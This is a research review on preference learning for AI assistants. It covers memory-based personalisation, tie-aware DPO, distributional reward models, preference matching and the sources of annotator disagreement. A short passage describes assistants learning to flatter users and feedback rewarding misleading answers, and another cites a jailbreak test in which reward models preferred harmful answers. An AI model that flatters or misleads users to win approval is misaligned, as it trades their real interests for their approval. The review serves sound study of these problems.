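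An assistant can remember a user's preference correctly and still be wrong to apply it, as when a physicist asks for an account of Schrödinger's cat to read to her young daughter. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight current models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The models first chose among four prepared replies, then wrote their own.

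| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 11% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54% | 13% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

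In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

Lu and colleagues scored the two kinds of success differently, so the results are not directly comparable. One language model wrote the situations, and another judged the written answers. The scores for written answers also exclude pairs in which either answer covered both possibilities without choosing, which is roughly how the layered answer works. Still, the failure persisted when the researchers shortened the list of memories. A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, helped somewhat. It raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable written answers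 from 18% to 27%, but the model still used the preference in both situations 54% of the time.

### Stereotypes, privacy and flattery

A system that infers what it hasn't asked has to assume that people are typical of those who resemble them. CAPE asks fewer questions by doing this, and Bose and colleagues warn that the patterns it learns could carry social biases. A developer who checks only whether overall accuracy passes the 90% threshold could miss the harm to one group. Suppose an assistant correctly identifies 98% of beginners but only 80% of experts. It is right 90.8% of the time, so it narrowly beats the layered answer overall, but experts average 0.8 instead of the 0.9 they would have got from the layered answer.

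Privacy is a problem even when the guesses are right. To learn from someone's choices, a developer must keep them, or at least the weights inferred from them, which can also be revealing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cautions that predicting someone would like an answer based on their memories does not mean they consent to having those memories stored. Its participants could edit their profiles before submitting them. CAPE needs no history, but replies to a few questions can still be sensitive.

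These methods also learn what pleases a user, which may differ from what helps. A beginner who enjoys being treated as an expert could train the assistant to send explanations they can't follow. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies could reward misleading answers, and that their method does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from manipulation. Researchers have built tests for flattery caused by an assistant's memory of the user, including OP-Bench and PersistBench, but the personalisation studies described here mostly measure whether users or judges prefer the result.

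Supporters can answer some of these objections by giving users control. Bose and colleagues recommend that assistants disclose when an answer rests on an inferred preference and let the user correct it. This would help an expert whom the assistant has mistaken for a beginner, if the expert notices. It would help less with flattery, since a flattered user has no reason to correct the assistant.

The other reply is to personalise only when the evidence is strong, and otherwise to ask or give a general answer. This requires a system whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 73% of people's clear preferences overall, but 89% in the quarter of cases where it was most confident. Choosing between two answers is a different task from identifying a reader's level, so the 90% threshold doesn't apply to it directly. But the result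 suggests that an assistant could use memory only when its predictions are most reliable.

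## The case for keeping several acceptable answers

Pooling, stating the context and personalising are all ways to find a best answer, whether for everyone, for a described reader or for one person. A fourth view is that it is a mistake to demand a winner. Many open-ended requests have an acceptable set, meaning all the answers that would do. When an annotator has to choose between two answers in that set, an acceptable answer is recorded as the loser, and training then makes it rarer. Researchers who hold this view change the question annotators are asked, the formula used to learn from their replies, or the target of the assistant's training.

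### Accepting or rejecting each answer

The simplest change is to ask people whether each answer is acceptable and let them accept as many as they like. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 participants in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. Their example is the question of when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963, so training a model toward one date would suppress the other.

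The researchers drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, then had language models write prompts and three answers to each. Three participants judged every answer to each of the 107 prompts left after filtering. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A method that kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

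That figure is less telling than it looks, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 64.9%. Suppose every judgment were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, whatever the prompt or answer. The chance that an answer wins over at least two of its three judges would be

0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers do so would be

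0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 ≈ 0.805

Chance alone would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, close to the 85 observed. The result is also close to chance under a stricter test, with all three judges accepting at least two answers on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

Three votes per answer are too few for this match to prove that the judgments were independent, but it does mean that the 79% adds little to the fact that people accepted most of what they read. Several answers usually pass when people can accept more than one, but the figure cannot show that cultural frames are the reason. The instructions could also explain it, because they told participants that there was "no single correct answer". Another possible explanation is the answers themselves. The models were supposed to write one that agreed, one that disagreed and one that balanced the two, but on sensitive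 prompts they sometimes drifted toward safe, hedged positions that few people would reject.

Chua and colleagues reply that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority (the correlation was −0.09). But the result would be the same if participants had judged independently. A participant's own vote counts toward the majority, so an answer they accept needs one of the other two votes, and it would get one 88% of the time however many answers they accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a question about whether a private company should use Bahasa Melayu, the national language, all three judges accepted practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business custom, because it explained both sides. But the researchers offer such cases as illustrations and don't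 estimate how common they are.

Judging each answer separately would fix the problem in the worked example. If readers accept any explanation of Schrödinger's cat that is worth at least 0.5 to them, everyone accepts the layered answer (L), 60% accept the plain one (P) and 40% accept the technical one (T). A beginner's slight preference for P no longer counts as a full win over L, because the beginner accepts both answers.

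The fix depends on how good an answer must be before readers accept it. If they accept only answers worth more than 0.9, nobody accepts L, and P ranks first again. If the threshold is low, a vague answer worth 0.55 to everyone would be accepted as often as L. Acceptance judgments can identify adequate answers, but a developer who wants good ones still needs a way to rank them.

### Training on ties

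Comparisons can also leave both answers acceptable if annotators may call a tie and the training formula can use it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta left out pairs of similar answers when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. They instead replaced the Bradley-Terry formula inside DPO with two formulas from the 1960s and 1970s that give ties their own probability.

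Rao and Kupper's formula assumes that people cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α. With d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), and σ for the Bradley-Terry function,

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. Davidson's formula keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between a win for A and a win for B, and adds a third term for ties:

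P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / S

P(tie) = 2ν × exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / S

Here S is the sum of exp(r(A)), exp(r(B)) and the tie term, so that the three probabilities add up to 1, and ν sets how common ties are. The researchers chose α and ν so that two equally good answers tie half the time, which gives these probabilities for a win by A, a tie and a win by B:

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
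|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, none, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 73%, none, 27% | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 3 | 95%, none, 5% | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

During training, a win pushes the two scores apart and a tie pulls them together.

The experiments covered translation and summarisation. For each Chinese or French sentence, a model wrote 32 English translations, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the researchers first trained a model with DPO and then, for each prompt, treated the pair that the model separated least as tied.

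Performance fell when ordinary DPO was trained on the tied pairs with the slightly higher-scoring answer labelled as the winner. Models trained on the tied pairs with either of the new formulas performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. They also learned to recognise ties. On new Chinese translations, the Rao-Kupper version classified 72% of tied pairs and 75% of clear ones correctly. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs got 87% of the clear ones right but only 33% of the tied ones, and it typically rated one of two near-identical translations as almost certain to win. Such false certainty can make an assistant drop a good answer.

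These experiments test the formulas but not whether annotators would use a tie button well, because no person labeled any of the ties. The tied pairs were also close in quality by design, unlike a plain and a technical explanation that different readers would rank differently.

In the worked example, most of the benefit would come from simply offering the tie button. Suppose readers call a tie whenever two answers differ by no more than 0.1 in usefulness to them. Beginners then call P and L a tie, and experts call L and T a tie. In each case, the other group chooses L. Davidson's formula in effect counts a tie as half a win for each side, so L averages 75% against its rivals, P 45% and T 30%. L would still come first if the developer discarded the ties, because everyone who expressed a preference between L and another answer would have chosen L.

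A tie between two answers doesn't guarantee that readers will see both. In DPO, equal scores mean that training hasn't changed how often the assistant gives one answer relative to the other. If the starting assistant wrote the plain explanation 99 times for every technical one, a tie would preserve that ratio.

### Letting people say they cannot decide

People also hesitate when each answer is clearly better in a different way. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate this conflict from indifference. In the simplest version of their model, a person gives each priority j a weight w_j, and the first option leads the second by D_j on that priority (a negative D_j means that it trails). Two sums decide the response:

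total difference = Σ w_j × |D_j|

net difference = Σ w_j × D_j

If the total is small, the person is indifferent because the options hardly differ on anything they care about. If the total is large but the net is small by comparison, the person is conflicted. If the total is large and the net is also large relative to it, the person can decide. Suppose a teacher gives clarity and precision equal weight, and the plain explanation scores 0.8 higher on clarity while the technical one scores 0.8 higher on precision. The total is 0.8 and the net is zero, so the teacher is conflicted. The same teacher would be indifferent between two plain explanations that differ by a few words.

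A "can't decide" response can be more informative than a forced choice. Suppose we don't know how much weight the teacher gives to clarity, and people feel torn when the considerations favoring each answer differ by less than 40% of their total. Ignoring random error, a forced choice of the plain answer shows only that the weight on clarity is above 0.5. If the teacher can also answer "can't decide", choosing the plain answer shows that the weight is above 0.7, and answering "can't decide" shows that it is between 0.3 and 0.7.

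Flanigan and Si measured the benefit with simulated people who decided which of five candidates should receive something scarce, such as a kidney. Each candidate had five features, and the system chose its questions to learn the weights as fast as possible. The error in the weights could range from 0 to 2. With moderately frequent indecision, the results after 100 questions were:

| Treatment of indecision | Error in the weights |
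|---|---|
| The system learns from it | 0.014 |
| People must choose, with well-behaved random error | 0.16 |
| The system discards undecided replies | 0.34 |

The system that learned from indecision needed only about 25 questions to bring the error below 0.05. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough.

Forced choices did more damage when people were biased in how they resolved their indecision. In one test, undecided people picked the candidate most like themselves. The rule learned from their choices lost 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but 39% in the worst case. An annotator who can't decide between two explanations and picks the one pitched at their own level would introduce a similar bias.

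These gains depend on people reporting indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might overuse the button to save effort, and that the benefit may shrink when the system cannot choose its questions, as with a fixed set of comparisons. The decisions they consider are also harder than most requests to an assistant. They found signs of hesitation in 18 of 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney, but fewer people would hesitate between two explanations of Schrödinger's cat.

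### Scores with a spread

A developer with ordinary comparisons can change the reward model instead, so that it gives each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, as if readers' scores followed a bell curve. The probability of a choice becomes

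P(A preferred) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

The method gives a warning when hidden context matters, even if nobody knows what the context is. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance between answers' means / (that variance + average variance within an answer)

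An r² near 1 means that the text of the answer explains most of the variation in scores. For the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 on its harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 on the two sets combined.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, asked whether such models can detect which pairs divide people. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with several annotators per pair. The 2023 method learns only from which answer won, but Zhang and colleagues also trained their bell-curve model on ties and on the strength of each preference. They treated a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Another of their models predicted how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5.

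Detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each answer a single score, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of division.

| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Picks the preferred answer, MultiPref | Picks the preferred answer, HelpSteer2 |
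|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 | 66% | 68% |
| Single score, every label | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65% | 68% |
| Bell curve, 2023 method | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% | 57% |
| Bell curve, with ties and strength | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66% | 68% |
| Predicted ratings | not tested | 0.65 | not tested | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 over single-score models, which did slightly worse than guessing. The best new models therefore still rank about 35% to 40% of such comparisons in the wrong order. That may be good enough to choose pairs for a person to inspect, but it is a weak basis for automatic decisions about individual prompts. The new models predict which answer people prefer as well as the single-score models do, or nearly as well.

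The spread is also hard to interpret, because doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale with two quality bars. If the model knows what share of judgments would put an answer above each bar, it can solve for both unknowns:

spread = (high bar − low bar) / (z_low − z_high)

mean = low bar + spread × z_low

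Each z is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. With the low bar at 0 and the high bar at 1, an answer that 80% of judgments place above the low bar and 20% place above the high one has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.59. If the shares are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is only 0.24, so people largely agree that the answer is middling.

In the experiments, either another reward model or a DeepSeek model acting as judge supplied the labels for the two bars. With labels from the reward model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73% to 82% for a small model trained on MultiPref. Some of that gain may come from the small model learning from a stronger one. Because a single automatic judge supplied each label, the learned spread may also partly measure how unpredictable that judge is rather than how much readers disagree.

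### What a trainer can do with the spread

One use is to train cautiously, rewarding an answer for its score near the bottom of its range instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on their jailbreak test, where an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The model with fixed score levels initially did so in 32% of pairs, but this fell to 13% when the researchers compared answers by the score at the lowest 1% of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. Harmful answers had scored well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their ranges were wide and they scored lower under the cautious rule.

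*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found a similar benefit in ordinary use. When a reward model chose among several answers by comparing a low point in each answer's range of likely scores, a separate, larger reward model scored the chosen answers higher.

In the worked example, a cautious rule would select L, which is worth 0.9 to everyone. P and T each have a range that starts at 0, because each is useless to some readers. To apply the rule, the model must have learned the true ranges, which it can't do from anonymous binary labels. A cautious rule can also favour bland answers. If L didn't exist, the rule would select a vague answer worth 0.3 to everyone over the plain answer, which averages 0.6. It would also penalise a strange, ambitious story that some readers would love and others would hate.

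Developers can also use the spread to decide which prompts belong in a test. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, by how likely annotators were to give the same answer both a 1 and a 5. For 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts, some models refused the request and others did not. Another 8 were too vague to have one meaning. In six of the vague cases, a model asked the user what they meant, and WildBench's automatic judge marked that model down in five. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

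An assistant can respond to a vague prompt by asking a question or by covering several readings in one reply, as the layered answer covers two kinds of reader. On another set of vague prompts, an automatic judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification. A developer who trains against such a judge will teach the assistant to cover several readings and seldom ask, even when one short question would have produced a better answer.

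### Matching how often people prefer each answer

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* changes the target of training itself. Instead of amplifying the majority's preference, its method, preference matching, gives each answer a probability proportional to

exp(score)

so that a 73-27 split among annotators becomes a 73-27 split in the assistant's output when there are two possible answers. To reach this target, training maximises

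average score + entropy

Entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the assistant's answers, and it is higher when the assistant spreads its probability over more of them. By the same reasoning as for the KL penalty, this objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the target, so it is highest when the assistant's probabilities match the target. The paper proves that no other term that depends only on an answer's probability produces this match, apart from additions that don't change the optimum. It proposes matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, because matching on an arithmetic question would make the assistant give a wrong sum as often as people mistakenly prefer it.

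The pure version failed in practice. Nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards the assistant for spreading probability over them too. One small model produced unreadable text. The researchers therefore applied the term only to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

With this change, the mismatch between the assistant's frequencies and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, where 0 is a perfect match. At the same setting, the answers became more than twice as long and somewhat less natural by a standard measure. The method is meant to protect variety, but measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

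Even perfect matching would help the readers in the worked example very little. With pooled scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27, the assistant gives P about 43% of the time, L 33% and T 25%. Average usefulness is 0.65, barely above the untrained assistant's 0.63 and far below the 0.9 from always giving L. Experts average 0.54, up from 0.06 under standard RLHF, but beginners drop from 0.99 to 0.72, and a quarter of the time they get equations they cannot follow.

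Random variation is harmless when every reader would be content with any of the answers, as with two good opening lines for a story, but it makes an assistant less useful when each answer suits a different reader. Suppose 60% of readers are beginners who need P and 40% are experts who need T. If the assistant chose at random, giving P 60% of the time and T 40% of the time, its average usefulness would be 0.52, below the 0.6 from always giving P. If it gave P to every beginner and T to every expert, the frequencies would be the same and average usefulness would be 1.

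## Is disagreement between annotators error or a difference in need?

The four views differ on why annotators disagree. Pooling labels is right if most dissenting labels are mistakes, but if they reflect different needs, pooling discards information that proponents of the other three views try to use.

Developers often process their data as if dissent were error. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, kept only the three judgments on each pair that agreed most, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* had done. When five annotators split three to two, this can remove both dissenting judgments and make the annotators look unanimous. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) object to treating all disagreement this way. They separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from "human label variation", their term for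 legitimate disagreement. Training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but they argue that developers cannot and should not eliminate the variation.

### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who reexamined the individual labels in two datasets built mainly from real users' open-ended requests.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
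| Pairs of answers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

MultiPref's annotators compared the two answers directly and could mark a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

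These rates don't show why annotators disagree. Four annotators who all want the same thing would still disagree on 40% of pairs if each independently picked the wrong answer 12% of the time. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when annotators on both sides have strong preferences, although someone who misreads an answer can also have a strong preference.

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when their lists of causes for a pair had to match exactly. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed moderately well, but they often attributed the same disagreement to different causes.

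| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

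The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. In a typical verbosity case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. In an underspecified request, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt.

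Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, since factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. Xu and colleagues cite the same work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases. But the "errors" in the table are mistakes in the answers. In one example, a user wanted an algorithm for a number theory problem, and an answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. The table doesn't separate disagreements where one annotator missed such a mistake, which is an annotation error, from those where both noticed it and one minded less, which is a difference in priorities.

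The list also has no category for an annotator who skimmed the answers or clicked the wrong button. The coders inferred each cause from the text without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. Two long answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder can usually find a possible reason for disagreement. Coding some pairs on which annotators agreed would have been a useful check. If those answers differed in length just as often, verbosity would be a weaker explanation for the disagreements.

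### A real Schrödinger's cat pair

Zhang and colleagues define complexity disagreements as those over answers that suit users with different backgrounds and goals. In one example from MultiPref, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asks for an explanation because they aren't sure what it means. One answer says that Schrödinger was illustrating what he saw as a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. The other says that the story illustrates the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics.

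In this case, the prompt gives a good idea of the user's background. Someone who has only overheard the term is probably a beginner, so an annotator judging on the user's behalf has a reason to prefer the answer that doesn't mention the Copenhagen interpretation. An annotator who chose the other answer may have missed the hint or judged the answers as a reader who knows some physics. They may also have thought a curious beginner would benefit from a name to look up, or preferred the rest of the answer.

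These explanations call for different responses. An annotator who missed the hint made an error. An annotator with a physics degree who chose what they would like to read expressed a real preference, but the wrong one for this user. Only an annotator who considered what a beginner needs and reached a different conclusion from the others disagrees about the right answer for this user.

### Preferences made up on the spot

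Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no settled preference to record. RLHF rests on the assumptions that people have preferences about answers, that the task measures them, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal. Critics of combining labels mostly attack the last assumption, while Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two.

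In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator may pick the plain explanation today while thinking about clarity, then pick the technical one next week while thinking about thoroughness. Two annotators who disagree for this reason don't need different assistants, and a system that personalised its answers to them would be learning from what each happened to be thinking about at the time.

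Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In 44 of these 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

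The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement problems, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These figures don't measure how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also report that every inconsistency over generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from how they distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which is by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

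PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, tests whether wording affects ratings by using three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The same person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a more technically worded version at 0.

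This evidence applies only partly to choices between two answers. A person can rate an answer 87 one day and 54 the next and still prefer it to the alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments. Comparing explanations of a physics concept involves fewer such judgments than comparing answers to a question about harm or politics.

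PluriHarms also complicates the case for pooling labels, because averaging removes errors only if they don't lean in one direction. The less consistent half of its annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the tendency is real, collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not correct it.

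### Asking the same people again

The most direct test is to have the same people repeat the comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called one answer much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). They changed about a quarter of their strong preferences even though they were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to imagine a reader.

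With so few cases, the true rates could be from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 74% for slight ones. These ranges overlap, so the study doesn't show that strong preferences are more stable, although that would be unsurprising. Moving to the scale's "about the same" option also counted as a change.

If these rates applied to MultiPref, much of its disagreement would be unstable. Only 11% of its pairs, just over a quarter of the divided ones, have strong preferences on both sides. In the other divided pairs, at least one side had only slight preferences, which people in the memory study changed about 40% of the time. In HelpSteer2, more than 60% of divided pairs have strong preferences on both sides. But if two annotators with strong opposing preferences each had a 73.9% chance of keeping their side, both would do so only about 55% of the time.

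Subtracting how often people disagree with themselves from how often they disagree with each other shows how much of the disagreement persists. The memory study measured only how often people disagreed with themselves, and its overall rate of change was 32%. Pitis and colleagues put agreement between annotators at about 65%, or 35% disagreement. Subtracting one figure from the other would leave almost no persistent disagreement, but this isn't valid because the figures come from different people judging different kinds of answers.

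Other repeat tests had more favourable results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, studied a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. They had experts repeat their own earlier comparisons after at least two weeks, and report that the experts' preferences stayed stable. Experts asking about their own field may have firmer standards than people comparing answers to everyday questions. Some inconsistency is normal in any judgment on a scale. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated them again after a delay with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and most changes were small.

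*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that annotators in MultiPref were not clicking at random. Besides choosing an overall winner, they judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers applied a rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in just 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that person's own scores, but in 28.8% when applied to the average of the other annotators' scores. Using one other annotator's scores instead of the average produced a similar gap, so averaging was not the cause.

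The annotators therefore made choices that were consistent with their own scores, but disagreed with one another about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless. Misclicks are unlikely to explain most of this disagreement. That doesn't show the preferences would last, because someone can make up a preference on the spot and then give scores that match it. The test also leaves out disagreements over which criterion matters more, because the rule doesn't apply when each answer is better on a different criterion.

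### When people call a tie

A tie option lets people say that they don't mind which answer they get, but how often they use it varies widely:

| Source of the judgments | Ties |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, as reported in *ResponseRank* (2025) | 26% |
| Three Arena datasets, in Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* | 30% to 40% |
| Pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, in Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | 11% (median) |
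| SciArena | 8%, plus 3% "both bad" |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 18% |

Lee found that ties are more common when the measured difference between two models is small. The main analysis covers 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% across the six close ones, in which neither model won more than 60% of those votes. The correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin across all the pairs was −0.575. These figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs.

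Ties were more common in close contests, which suggests that indifference contributes to some even splits, since two firm camps of equal size would not produce extra ties. But visitors still picked a winner in almost four-fifths of votes on the close pairs, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. We also can't tell from these data whether different people disagreed about the same answers, because nearly every prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models, and a model might win half its contests by being better at poetry and worse at code.

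Tang and colleagues studied 106,000 Arena contests and reached a different conclusion. Ties had almost no link to how close the two models' overall ratings were. In a sample of 3,000 that GPT-4.1 labelled for difficulty and objectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The two findings are compatible if overall ratings are a poor guide to how two particular models compare, since models with equal ratings can have very different strengths.

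For open-ended tasks, the more important result may be that Arena's visitors were less likely to call a tie on the most subjective questions. Several answers to such questions can be acceptable, and participants in *Hidden Consensus* accepted most of what they read, but Arena's visitors still tended to prefer one answer. A single vote can't show whether they would prefer the same one the next day.

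### Which disagreements are likely to last

No study has yet repeated comparisons for each of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified, so any ranking of how long they last is tentative. The evidence for lasting disagreement is strongest for preferences about length. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences in how much people in PRISM reward longer answers. Disagreements about refusals could also last where they reflect firm moral views, although the reactor example shows that ratings of harm can depend on wording.

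Disagreements over underspecified tasks are less likely to reflect lasting preferences. An annotator who reads the PostgreSQL request as a call for role-play might read it differently next time, and one more sentence in the prompt would make the intended reading clear. Disagreements over mistakes in an answer should also become less common if annotators have time to check. Differences in aesthetic taste may or may not last, since a person may have a lasting dislike of rhyme but no firm view about which of two comic poems is better.

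Persistent differences between annotators can also be hard to see in single judgments. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their decisions. Given one decision and its explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 decisions and their explanations, it succeeded 96% of the time. The classifier relied partly on writing style, so the result shows that annotators' habits become clearer across many judgments but doesn't measure differences in preference.

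Expertise seems to account directly for only a small part of the recorded disagreement. Complexity was a cause in 10% of divided pairs, or about 4% of all pairs in MultiPref and 2% in HelpSteer2. With 100 coded pairs per dataset, the true figure could be from about 6% to 17% of divided pairs. Expertise may also explain some disagreements about length, because a beginner may need steps that an expert would rather skip.

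The low share doesn't mean that few readers need a different level of explanation. Annotators can disagree about difficulty only when the two answers differ in difficulty. If both explanations of Schrödinger's cat are written for the same imagined reader, the labels can't show that someone else needed another version. Annotators also judge for strangers, so a physicist and a novice may both correctly choose the plain answer for a user who sounds like a beginner.

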